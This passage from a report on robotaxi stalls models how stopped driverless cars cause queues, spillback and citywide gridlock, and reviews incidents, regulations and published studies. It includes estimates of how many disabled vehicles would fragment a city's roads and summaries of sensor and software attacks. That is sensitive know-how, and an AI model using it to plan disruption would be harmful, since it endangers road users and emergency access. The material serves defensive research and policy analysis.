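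The Oak Street car stopped for real water, which was not obviously a mistake, since another Waymo had driven into flood water in Atlanta earlier in the year. Its error was staying in a lane that other drivers needed. A false obstacle could cause the same problem, because a car that stops for one also has to find somewhere harmless to wait.

Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm. It paused the service at about 11 am, and the service was still paused at 3 pm. Before the next storm, it stopped rides across the Bay Area, starting on 23 November (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

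Waymo also suspended its service after the mass order and during the power cut. This is a sensible way to keep more cars from getting stuck, but it means an attacker may not have to stall the whole fleet to deny people their trips. Enough stalled cars in one area might lead the company to suspend service there, though how many it would take is unknown.

The delays in the following table are not strictly comparable, because some are how long a robotaxi stood still and others are how long it held up someone else.

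| Incident | Driverless cars involved | Longest reported delay | Who got the cars moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone protests, 2023 | Usually one at a time | About 10 minutes until help came, by the protesters' estimate | Company teams |
| Mass order, July 2025 | About 50 | No rides in the area until the next morning | Apparently the cars themselves |
| Power cut, December 2025 | 829 in the area, with 1,593 stops | 41 minutes for a public transport vehicle, 40 for an ambulance | Mostly the cars themselves; people retrieved at least 63 |
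| Wuhan, March 2026 | At least 100 | Up to 2 hours for passengers | Police, officials and company staff attended |
| Green light, May 2026 | 2 | About 50 minutes, by one driver's account | Unknown |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | More than 30 | At least 2 hours | Waymo's roadside team and tow trucks |
| Floods, November 2026 | Several | Unknown | Unknown |

### California's rules on stalled cars

On 28 April, shortly before the fireworks, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules for driverless cars in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also issue electronic geofencing directives that require driverless cars to stay out of an area or leave it.

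The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026), three days before the stalls in the Presidio.

The 30-second rule addresses one of the failures in the power cut, when dispatchers spent an average of five minutes on each call, but it would not have put a roadside team any closer to the blocked ambulance. A geofencing directive works only on cars that can still move. During the power cut, the city told driverless car companies at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to avoid the area around the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo was still blocking the street several minutes later.

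Companies must also give first responders a plan for dealing with their cars, including how to remove one from the road. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that companies must also help train them. When remote staff can't end a stall, this may be the most useful of the rules, because police or firefighters often arrive before the company's own team.

Since 1 July, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond. Wilson explains that officers could previously pull over a driverless car but had no driver to ticket. The notice goes to the company even if someone else caused the stop, so after an attack the company would have to show that its car had been deceived, which would at least give it a reason to examine the sensor data.

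The DMV can do much more than issue a notice. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban was a response to Waymo's cars repeatedly driving into active construction zones rather than to stalls, but it shows that the regulator is willing to restrict a large fleet at short notice.

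After the fireworks, Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic before deploying them at major events. US Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a bill on company hotlines and training for first responders, as KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports.

SFMTA had already asked the CPUC in February to require emergency plans scaled to the size of a company's fleet, and to make companies tell cities where their cars stop and for how long. The agency wants this information for disaster planning, but it could also help reveal an attack. Repeated stalls at one junction, with no roadworks or power cut to explain them, would justify looking for a laser or a badly placed box.

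## From stalled cars to traffic congestion

A stalled robotaxi may carry only one passenger, but it can delay hundreds of people in other vehicles. The total delay depends on how busy the road is, how many lanes it has and how long the car stays stopped.

Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour, and capacity is the highest flow a road can carry. If vehicles arrive faster than the road can let them through, the surplus waits in a queue.

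### One car in one lane

Suppose that a street has two lanes in one direction, which together can carry 1,400 vehicles an hour, and that 1,200 arrive. A driverless car then stalls in one lane, and the other lane can carry only 700. The queue grows by

1,200 − 700 = 500 vehicles an hour

If the car stays there for 30 minutes, 250 vehicles are waiting when it leaves. The two open lanes can then carry 1,400 vehicles an hour, but 1,200 an hour keep arriving, so the queue shrinks by only 200 an hour and takes another 75 minutes to clear.

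A graph of the queue over time is a triangle that rises to 250 vehicles and returns to zero after 1.75 hours. Its area is the total delay:

½ × 250 × 1.75 ≈ 219 vehicle-hours

One vehicle-hour is one vehicle delayed by an hour. In this example, about 2,100 vehicles pass through the queue, and each loses a little over six minutes on average and 12.5 minutes at most. The robotaxi's own half-hour delay is a tiny part of the total.

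The queue and the delay depend heavily on how busy the road already was. If 1,000 vehicles an hour arrived instead of 1,200, the queue would peak at 150 vehicles and the total delay would be about 66 vehicle-hours, 70% less. With fewer than 700 arrivals an hour, no lasting queue would form, so a stall late at night might delay hardly anyone except the passenger.

The calculation leaves out drivers who turn off to avoid the queue, and their leaving would reduce the delay. It may also overestimate the open lane's capacity, because vehicles have to merge into that lane. If the lane carried only 600 vehicles an hour, the total delay would rise from 219 to 300 vehicle-hours.

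### Why long stops cost so much more

The same calculation works for any stop. If *a* is the number of arrivals an hour, *c* the full capacity, *r* the capacity that remains during the stop and *T* the length of the stop in hours, then

total delay = (a − r) × (c − r) / (2 × (c − a)) × T²

For the two-lane street, this comes to 875 × T². Doubling the length of the stop quadruples the delay, because the queue grows twice as long and takes twice as long to form and clear.

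Congestion is worse on a single-lane street, because a stalled car blocks it completely unless drivers can go round it. The table compares the two-lane street with an equally full single-lane street, which has 600 arrivals an hour and a capacity of 700. The longest stop in the table is 50 minutes, which is how long a driver in Wilson's account reported being stuck behind two Waymos at a green light.

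| Length of stop | Two lanes, one blocked: peak queue | Time to clear afterwards | Total delay (vehicle-hours) | Single lane: peak queue | Time to clear afterwards | Total delay (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 17 | 5 minutes | 1 | 20 | 12 minutes | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 83 | 25 minutes | 24 | 100 | 1 hour | 58 |
| 30 minutes | 250 | 75 minutes | 219 | 300 | 3 hours | 525 |
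| 50 minutes | 417 | 125 minutes | 608 | 500 | 5 hours | 1,458 |

The largest numbers are unrealistic, since drivers would turn round long before the queue reached 500 vehicles, and rush hour would end in less than five hours. But the pattern shows why quick help is valuable. Remote staff who free a car after two minutes instead of ten prevent 96% of the delay.

An intermittent attack also causes much less delay than a continuous one. Fifteen separate two-minute stops block the two-lane street for the same half hour in total, but if the queue clears between stops, they cause about 15 vehicle-hours of delay instead of 219.

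Double parking is a more realistic comparison, since a double-parked lorry blocks a lane much as a stalled robotaxi does. In *A Data-Driven and Integrated Evaluation of Area-wide Impacts of Double Parking*, Gao, Ozbay and Marsico (2020) simulated the morning rush hour in a part of midtown Manhattan with 24 junctions. They used parking tickets, complaints to the city, tweets and their own observations to estimate how often vehicles double-parked there. Without double parking, the average simulated trip was 77.5 seconds shorter, and drivers on the worst streets might save more than 20% of their travel time.

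Eighth Avenue had 3–11 double-parked vehicles an hour on each stretch of road, fewer than Sixth Avenue's 4–32, but its traffic was disrupted more. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because most stops on Sixth Avenue were by taxis and cars that left within a minute, while lorries stayed longer on Eighth. This explanation fits the calculation above, but Eighth Avenue also leads to a busy roundabout, which may have contributed.

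### When the queue reaches the next junction

If each waiting vehicle needs about 8 metres, a 200-metre block holds 25 vehicles per lane. The queue would fill such a block in six minutes in the two-lane example and in two and a half minutes on the single-lane street.

The queue then reaches the junction behind it, an effect traffic engineers call spillback. Drivers who enter the junction on a green light may find no room to leave it, so they are still there when the light changes and block the cross street. A queue then forms on that street too, although no car has stalled there.

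If these queues extend right round a block, the first car in each queue is blocked by the last car in the next, and none can move until one turns off or reverses. The delays in the table leave out spillback, so they are too low for a street with a busy junction close behind the stalled car.

Spillback also leaves less time for help to arrive. A roadside team that arrived after ten minutes would be quick compared with the response in the San Francisco incidents, but too late to keep the queue from reaching a junction 200 metres away.

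### How many stalled cars would break up Manhattan

One stalled car can cause a local jam. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) examines how many it would take to stop traffic across Manhattan.

They assumed that hackers disable many internet-connected cars at once and that each car stops where it is. They mention false sensor data about objects on the road as one cause, but the calculation works for any cause.

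The first simulations used a looped three-lane road. Randomly chosen cars stopped, and the others drove round them where they could. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the simulations and continued at roughly 400 vehicles an hour per lane in the rest. Thomas's summary in *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt* reverses the result, saying that traffic stopped in 15%. The simulations covered every share of disabled cars from none to all, so neither figure is a forecast.

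Whether traffic stopped depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre and hardly at all on the number of other cars. Vivek and colleagues concluded that a road closes when disabled cars happen to stand close enough together, one in each lane, that nobody can drive between them. Percolation theory deals with this kind of problem, in which randomly scattered pieces either form an unbroken chain from one side to the other or leave a gap.

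They derived the probability of a closed road from the positions of the cars. Two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes leave no way through if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, which is twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. If *s* is this distance and *L* is the length of the road, the chance that two randomly placed cars are that close is

p = (s / L) × (2 − s / L)

On a road with ℓ lanes and *n* disabled cars in each, there are n^ℓ ways to pick one car from every lane, and each pick closes the road if all its neighbouring pairs are close enough. The probability that at least one does is

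P = 1 − (1 − p^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

For a two-lane road one kilometre long with six disabled cars in each lane, p is about 2.8% and there are 36 possible pairs, so P is about 64%. Adding a third lane with six disabled cars lowers P to about 15%, because three cars have to line up instead of two.

The formula matched the simulations closely. It also matched recordings of real traffic in which Vivek and colleagues marked random cars as disabled. The recordings show that the formula still works when cars are spaced as real drivers space them, though none of the recorded cars had actually stalled.

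Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. They closed each street at random according to its probability and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another. With few disabled cars, only small areas were cut off. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into pieces of similar size, none of them large. At about 20, nearly every street was closed.

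In the same calculation, drivers could reach nearly every hospital and fire station from anywhere in the city with up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. Access fell sharply once the road network broke up.

Thirteen stalled cars per kilometre of lane is one every 77 metres. That is about 10% of the cars that would fit bumper to bumper on Manhattan's streets, or about 30% of those on the road in intermediate traffic. According to Georgia Tech's press release *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), stalling about 20% of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and stalling about 10% would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

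Jesse Silverberg, one of the researchers, admitted to Thomas that 30% would be hard to reach. But a few manufacturers make a large share of the cars on the road. Vivek and colleagues estimate that disabling all the cars from one of the four largest during rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the network, and that disabling the cars from two manufacturers would almost certainly do so.

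### What the estimate leaves out

Vivek and colleagues treated each street as either open or closed and did not model spillback, in which a queue on one street blocks others. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, says in the Georgia Tech release that including spillback would probably significantly reduce the number of disabled cars needed. The study also placed the disabled cars at random, whereas an attacker might choose where cars stop. Yunker expects cities without a regular grid, such as Los Angeles, to be more vulnerable because they have fewer alternative routes.

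Other assumptions make the network look more fragile than it is. In the model, nobody tows the disabled cars or pushes them aside. The formula also counts every single-lane street as blocked as soon as the city has any disabled cars. At 13 disabled cars per kilometre, a 100-metre single-lane street would have 1.3 on average, but with random placement about 27% of such streets would have none.

No city has had an event that could test the estimate. Vivek and colleagues found that New York has at most about 30 traffic accidents at once, which is far too few for such a test.

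Their model also describes only the first moments after the cars stop. A later conference abstract by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, reports simulations of what happens next. The slowdown spreads from blocked roads to neighbouring roads, and given enough time, even a low share of disabled cars causes serious gridlock.

### Simulating spillback across a city

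Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, used a simulation to work out how fast such a jam could grow. He modelled light traffic on a small grid of 80 stretches of road, each 200 metres long with room for 25 vehicles, and blocked one stretch permanently. The queue filled that stretch, spilled into the roads next to it and kept spreading until it filled the whole grid.

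A typical trip used five of the 80 stretches, so one blocked stretch lay on about 6% of routes at first. Every further 25 stopped vehicles closed another stretch. If *h* is the number of stretches blocked at the start and *N* the number of stopped vehicles, the share of routes that a driver can't complete is

P = 1 − (1 − 5/80)^(h + N/25)

With one initial blockage and 250 stopped vehicles, this gives about 51%. The more routes the jam blocks, the more drivers run into it:

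growth of the jam = r × P × (1 − (N/K)²)

Here *r* is the rate at which vehicles enter the grid, and *K* is the number of vehicles it can hold (2,000). The last factor slows the growth as the grid fills. Vivek's formulas closely matched the simulations for several numbers of initial blockages.

Vans break down every day without paralysing a city, because someone moves them and other drivers find a way round. Vivek's formulas include neither response, so they imply that a single broken-down van could eventually bring a city to a halt. They show how a jam spreads if nobody responds, which is most relevant to the first minutes of a stall or to a day when the people who clear the road can't reach it.

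Vivek also extended the method to Boston, using trips that another team had inferred from mobile phone records of the morning rush hour. He assumed that every driver takes the fastest route. About 10% of those routes passed through one junction, and almost 80% passed through at least one of the busiest 5% of junctions. He estimated that if the busiest junctions closed, stopped vehicles would fill half of Boston's road space within two to four hours, depending on how many junctions closed at the start. Closing more than 5% did not speed up the jam.

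The Boston result is an extrapolation. It uses real trip data, but the traffic jam is calculated with an equation that Vivek tested on small artificial grids.

### Comparison with today's robotaxi fleets

In the Manhattan study, the street network as a whole stayed well connected with up to about 2,500 disabled cars, and more than 95% of streets remained open. But one random arrangement of 2,500 disabled cars closed over 70% of the streets in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

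Waymo had about 4,000 cars in the United States in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates for individual cities. San Francisco had the largest fleet, with more than 1,200 cars serving over 860 square kilometres. Los Angeles had more than 900 cars serving over 310 square kilometres.

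That is about 1.4 cars per square kilometre in San Francisco and 2.9 in Los Angeles. Manhattan covers about 59 square kilometres, so 2,500 disabled cars there would be about 42 per square kilometre, a density that left its network connected. Even if every Waymo in Los Angeles stalled at once, the density would be only about one-fifteenth of that.

The gap will shrink if Waymo grows as planned. DiMauro reports that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds that Waymo reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026, although its November recalls covered only 4,488. If the Los Angeles fleet grew fivefold within the same area, it would reach about 15 cars per square kilometre, roughly a third of the Manhattan figure.

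This comparison is rough because it leaves out other companies' robotaxis and differences between the cities' streets. It also assumes the cars are spread evenly, whereas robotaxis gather where people want rides. The fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio drew more than 30 Waymos into one small area, where they got stuck. Spillback from a few well-placed stalled cars can jam a district long before a fleet is large enough to divide a city.

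The Wuhan stall suggests that reaching these numbers would probably take a shared fault or a break-in rather than a sensor attack. An expert named Koopman warns in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

Vivek and colleagues propose dividing connected cars among separate networks, so that a hacker who breaks into one can't reach the others. They estimate that with 20 equal-sized networks, a break-in at one would have less than a 10% chance of cutting Manhattan's streets into disconnected areas. A robotaxi company could divide its fleet this way, but that wouldn't protect against attacks that stall cars through their sensors.

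### Cars that slow traffic without stopping

An attacker can also cause congestion with cars that keep moving. In *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance*, Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021) studied adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a human-driven car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They considered an attack in which someone tampers with the ACC software before the cars are sold, so that the cars brake briefly at random times.

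When a car brakes in dense traffic, it can set off a wave of braking that travels backwards along the road as each driver reacts to the car in front. The wave soon dies out if traffic is light.

Gunter and colleagues simulated about three kilometres of a real US motorway with four to five lanes. Cars with adaptive cruise control made up 20% of the traffic, and the attacker controlled 5–20% of them, or 1–4% of all vehicles. In the strongest attack, a car slowed at 1 metre per second squared for 10 seconds. This reduced the average speed by over 7% in moderate traffic. In heavy traffic, the attacks reduced the number of vehicles that got through by up to 3%, but had no clear effect on average speed.

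They put the cost in moderate traffic at up to $307 per kilometre per hour, valuing each driver's time at $14 an hour. That is about 66 vehicle-hours of delay for every hour of the attack on the whole stretch. In the example at the start of this section, one car that blocked a lane for half an hour caused more delay than three hours of this attack. The roads are different, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that stopping a car causes far more delay than making many cars brake gently.

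The ACC attack is harder to notice than a stalled robotaxi, which is obvious to everyone behind it even if the cause is not. Gunter and colleagues trained a neural network on the speeds of normal cars to detect compromised ones, and it caught at most 11% of them in any simulated condition. When they made the attack more extreme, the network flagged groups of cars but could not distinguish the compromised ones from those stuck behind them. They also ran the attack on a real car, and two methods for detecting false messages on the car's internal network missed it.

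Gunter's attack needs tampered software, but false sensor data could have a similar effect. *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles* (2024) analyzes both kinds of attack mathematically. An attacker who made an ACC car underestimate the gap to the car ahead could slow it and the traffic behind it without causing a stop.

### Measured delays to buses and emergency vehicles

The measurements from real streets are mostly of individual vehicles. For example, the city's records of the San Francisco power cut give the delays to an ambulance and a public transport vehicle (about 40 minutes each), but not the length of the queues behind the stalled cars. The records therefore can't confirm the calculations above.

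Earlier records are even more limited. SFCTA's *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (2023) counts more than 600 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with traffic, public transport or emergency services. By then, Cruise and Waymo had driven about 4 million miles without a driver in San Francisco, less than the city's total traffic covers in a day. If both figures cover the same period, there was about one reported incident every 6,700 miles (10,700 km). This is not a stall rate, because the incidents include cars driving over fire hoses or entering roadworks.

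SFMTA wrote in 2023 that reported incidents had increased six-fold, though a larger fleet or more diligent reporting can also increase the number of reports. In a filing about Cruise, SFMTA had complained that the state's rules did not require companies to provide data on unexpected stops that obstructed streets and public transport. This helps explain why there are so few measurements of delays from the early years.

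It is also hard to tell how much of a measured delay a stalled car caused. Waymo blames the gridlock during the power cut mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. The dark lights would certainly have caused long queues even without robotaxis, but nobody can rerun the evening without the robotaxis to measure how much delay they added.

A simulation can make that comparison. *Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Incidents and Congestion with Implications for Sustainable Traffic Control* (2025) models part of Broadway in New York with private cars, buses and driverless vehicles. In one set of runs, a vehicle stops inside a junction and another hits it, while a control version leaves out the collision. These runs provide data for forecasting incidents, but the same method could estimate the delay to each bus on the route if a stalled robotaxi replaced the collision.

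Ambulances and fire engines need a separate estimate because they don't wait in a queue like other vehicles. On a wide road, drivers can pull aside to let them through, so the average delay overstates how long they are held up. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, drivers may have no room to pull aside. A ten-minute stall on the single-lane street in the table would put 100 vehicles, or about 800 metres of standing traffic, between an ambulance and the stalled car.

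Regulators have begun to address these delays. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the companies (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). That limit is generous for an emergency, and on the single-lane street a stall just short of it would have produced a queue of nearly 300 vehicles.

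## Why making the car less cautious is not a simple defence

Making driverless cars less ready to stop would help prevent these queues, but the cars would also drive on more often when the obstacle or red light was real. One serious collision can do more harm than thousands of short delays.

### The threshold for stopping

Suppose that the software estimates a probability *p* that an obstacle is real. Let *F* be the cost of a false stop and *C* the cost of a collision. On average, stopping costs less than driving on when

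(1 − p) × F < p × C

which is the same as

p > F / (F + C)

If a false stop does 100 units of harm and a collision does 1,000,000, the threshold for stopping is 100 / 1,000,100, or about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the hazard is real. These figures are illustrative, but the threshold stays low as long as a collision does far more harm than a false stop.

Weak evidence is enough to cross the threshold for stopping. Suppose the chance of an obstacle in the lane at a given moment is 1 in a million, and a sensor reading is 1,000 times as likely with an obstacle as without one. After that reading, the chance of a real obstacle is about 1 in 1,000. The car should stop, even though there would be no obstacle in about 999 out of 1,000 such stops.

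This caution makes sense for a single car in ordinary traffic, where misleading readings are rare and usually brief. But an attacker can produce them whenever and wherever they choose, for as long as the equipment works. Some people exploit the caution without any equipment. Wan and colleagues cite reports that human drivers "bullied" driverless cars from Waymo, Volvo and Uber. For example, a Waymo car had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of its caution.

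Suspecting an attack hardly changes the calculation. If the software calculates a 99.9% chance that an obstacle is false, the 1 in 1,000 chance that it is real is still ten times the threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the car should stop. Even CARLO, which was right about at least 99.5% of the vehicles it rejected, may have been wrong about up to 1 in 200. To be 95% confident that a check is wrong less than once in 10,000 rejections, researchers would need about 30,000 rejections without a mistake.

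The threshold varies, however, with the car's speed and the length of the stall. If a car creeps forward and a collision at that speed would cost 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. Speed-dependent safety buffers follow the same reasoning. Each minute of waiting also adds more delay than the last. On the two-lane street in the earlier example, the first minute of a stall causes about 0.24 vehicle-hours of delay, while the minute after the half-hour mark causes about 15. The car should therefore accept more risk to end a long stall than to avoid a short stop, but the wait itself is little evidence that the obstacle is false.

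### When an alarm stops the car

Attack detection does not solve this problem by itself, because the car still has to respond to an alarm. If it stops, the attacker has succeeded in stalling it. The attacker may not even need a convincing false obstacle, because crude interference could set off the alarm.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes a similar problem on a real driverless vehicle running production software. The researchers put malware inside the vehicle's LiDAR, and when it cut off the point cloud, the vehicle made an emergency stop that looked just like its response to an ordinary fault. Stopping is a reasonable response to a failed sensor, so it is hard to prevent this attack by changing how the vehicle responds. The malware could also hide a real obstacle, and in that test the vehicle drove into it.

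False alarms are another reason not to stop for every alarm. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) tested monitors that look for suspicious data on a car's internal network. Two of them, CANet and INDRA, raised an alarm on 1% of samples in normal operation. At that rate, a monitor checking ten samples a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a car that stopped each time would make little progress.

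The alarms were also weak evidence of an attack. One attack kept the car outside its lane for 9.21 of 9.6 seconds, but CANet's alarm rate rose only to 2.1% and INDRA's to 1.6%. These monitors do not check LiDAR or camera data for false objects, so their exact rates are a poor guide to how detectors that do would perform.

Much of the research goes no further than detecting attacks. Two thirds of the defences in the survey by Shen and colleagues were consistency checks, which can reveal an attack but do not end it. None of the defences aimed to prevent attacks altogether. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that most work still treats detection separately from control, offers only a few fixed responses, or lacks a good way to involve people.

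*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a system that responds to attacks without stopping the car. It regularly computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the driving software. In one test, it detected tampering within 0.03 seconds and restored a trusted configuration 0.002 seconds later. In another, the vehicle switched to a backup perception module, kept driving, and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack began.

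This works because the attack changes the software and the system has a clean copy. A laser or a roadside box leaves the software unchanged, so the hash would still match. A backup module that used the same sensor data and had the same weakness would make the same mistake.

### Other ways to respond

A car that suspects a false obstacle or a false red light has several alternatives to waiting, but each has its own risks.

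| Response | When it could help | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust one sensor | The other sensors show an empty lane | Ignoring the only sensor that detects a real obstacle |
| Creep forward | A closer view could settle the question | A low-speed collision, or entering a junction on red |
| Go round the obstacle or take a new route | There is room to manoeuvre | Entering an oncoming or closed lane |
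| Ask remote assistance | Staff can recognise the error and the car can act on their advice | A long wait, or bad advice |
| Pull over | There is a safe space beside the road | The trip still fails, although the lane is clear |

Letting the car distrust a sensor would also give attackers a new target. If they made a working LiDAR look compromised, the car might ignore a real obstacle that only the LiDAR had detected.

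Creeping forward is safer than driving on at full speed, but some obstacles are dangerous at any speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit on 20 April 2026, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away, but it was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The car had detected the danger correctly, but slowing down was not enough.

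A car that goes round an obstacle can end up in greater danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A false obstacle could conceivably cause the same error by giving the car another hazard to avoid, but the report does not mention an attack.

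Waymo updated its software in June to give construction zones more priority and to slow the car when it might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered one. But Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos still entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November.

The other incidents that month also involved cars that were not cautious enough. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic on a freeway. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

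Junctions controlled by a police officer complicate any rule for ignoring a suspicious red light. A driverless car could check the signal's state against the movement of other cars, but those cars may be going through a real red light because the officer waved them on. If the driverless car followed them, it could drive into the path of traffic the officer had not stopped.

Asking for help avoids leaving such judgements to the software, but the help may be better at some companies than at others. Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA in March that the companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote staff vary widely. In April, California's DMV adopted standards for these staff, including licensing qualifications, permits and training. Better training could reduce bad advice, but the companies would also need enough staff on duty to shorten the wait during a large outage.

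Pulling over is the best of these options for other road users, because it ends the queue. For the passenger, it is little better than a stall, because the car still does not complete the trip. The car is also least able to pull over where a stall is easiest to cause, at a junction with cars on every side.

### Stopping or driving on when radio messages fail

A complete loss of data is easier to detect than false data. In the tests of network monitors, a monitor that only checked whether messages were still arriving detected every loss immediately. The outcome then depends on how the car responds.

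Bello, Comert and colleagues compared two such fallback policies in the September 2026 simulation study *Human Driver Temperament*. The simulated cars drove along a street in South Carolina and relied on radio messages from each junction to know the state of its traffic light. An attacker parked at one junction flooded the channel with junk messages for 100 seconds. After half a second without a valid message, a car began switching to its fallback policy, and the switch took another second.

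Under the first policy, the car made a controlled stop before the stop line and waited there until the messages returned. Technical standards from 2021 define this type of fallback as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Under the second policy, the car switched to adaptive cruise control and kept driving on its own sensors, which in this model could not detect that the light was red.

Bello and colleagues varied the share of connected automated cars from 10% to 90% and tested four temperaments for the human drivers, from cautious to aggressive. They ran each combination from ten random starting points, with and without the attacker, and compared each attacked run with an attack-free run that had the same policy, drivers and traffic. Of 960 planned runs, 954 finished.

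| Effect of the attack | Controlled stop | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars running red lights | +12%, not significant | +68% |
| Conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths | −22% | −3%, not significant |
| Hard braking | +18%, borderline | +16%, not significant |

The controlled stop was clearly safer at red lights. A small increase in violations is still possible, because some cars lost the messages when they were already too close to the junction to stop comfortably. The borderline increase in hard braking also suggests the stops may have caused problems for the surrounding traffic.

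Whether the human drivers were aggressive or cautious did not detectably affect how much the attack increased red-light running. With cruise control as the fallback, though, the attack caused more hard braking around aggressive drivers than around cautious ones, because the aggressive drivers followed other cars more closely. A company that tested this fallback only among cautious drivers could miss the extra hard braking.

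Bello and colleagues did not measure delay or the number of vehicles that got through, so their study doesn't show how much the stops slowed traffic. They say the attack cleared queues because cars without messages stopped less at signals. Critical rear-end conflicts fell by about three percentage points whether cars kept driving or made controlled stops, but this explanation fits only the cars that kept driving.

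The queue calculation gives a rough idea of the missing delay. On the busy single-lane street in the earlier example, a car that blocked the lane for the full 100 seconds would cause about 1.6 vehicle-hours of delay, compared with 525 for a 30-minute stop. A policy of waiting until the messages return therefore causes little delay unless the attack is long.

Cars can also lose messages without an attacker. In the simulation, 61% of messages arrived when connected cars made up 10% of the traffic, but only 26% at 90%, because the cars competed for the same channel. The attack lowered this to about 18%. A car that makes a controlled stop when messages are lost could therefore stop needlessly on an ordinary day, especially once connected cars are common.

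The cars had to choose between stopping and driving on without knowing the light's colour because the model gave them no other way to find it out. A robotaxi with a working camera could stop at a red light and go at a green one without any radio message. The study is more relevant to a car that has no trustworthy information about the light, for instance because it has also detected an attack on its camera.

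### How many false stops to accept

The main argument for accepting some false stops is that caution protects people on every trip, while nobody has confirmed a sensor attack on a commercial robotaxi. According to Maxwell, Waymo's data show that its robotaxis are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's own comparison does not separate the effect of cautious planning from that of better sensors or constant attention. But the flood and the construction zones show what can happen when the software is not cautious enough.

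Even a small loss of caution can be expensive across a large fleet. Suppose a fleet's cars detect 100,000 doubtful obstacles a year, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real. If the cars drove on every time, they would avoid nearly 100,000 false stops but have 50 collisions. With the illustrative costs above, avoiding the stops would save about 10 million, while the collisions would cost 50 million.

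However, the company does not bear all of these harms. It can face lawsuits and a suspended permit after a collision, but the people in the queue bear most of the delay from a false stop. If the company considers only the harm to itself, its cars will stop too readily, and it will have too little reason to get them moving again.

Delays to emergency services strengthen the case for treating availability as a safety matter. In its July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) called a driverless car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public". It also noted that human drivers who obstruct first responders can face fines or even jail.

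The letter criticises cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, but also cars that drove into active emergency scenes or did not respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, so it is not simply a request for less caution.

The stopping rule can take ambulances into account. If one false stop in 10,000 blocks an ambulance, and that delay is as costly as a collision, the average cost of a false stop rises by 100 and the threshold doubles to about 1 in 5,000. The car would still stop on very weak evidence. If an ambulance is already waiting behind the car and the cost of staying put rises to 100,000, the threshold becomes about 1 in 11.

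The threat to ambulances therefore justifies making cars only slightly less cautious in general, but putting much more effort into clearing the way once a car has stopped. California's new rules concentrate on clearing the way. They require access to manual override systems and require companies to direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of receiving a geofencing directive.

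### Sharing suspect locations across a fleet

A single car has only its own sensor data and a few seconds to decide, but the company can compare data from many cars over hours or days. It can reduce the harm from an attack without making any of the cars less cautious.

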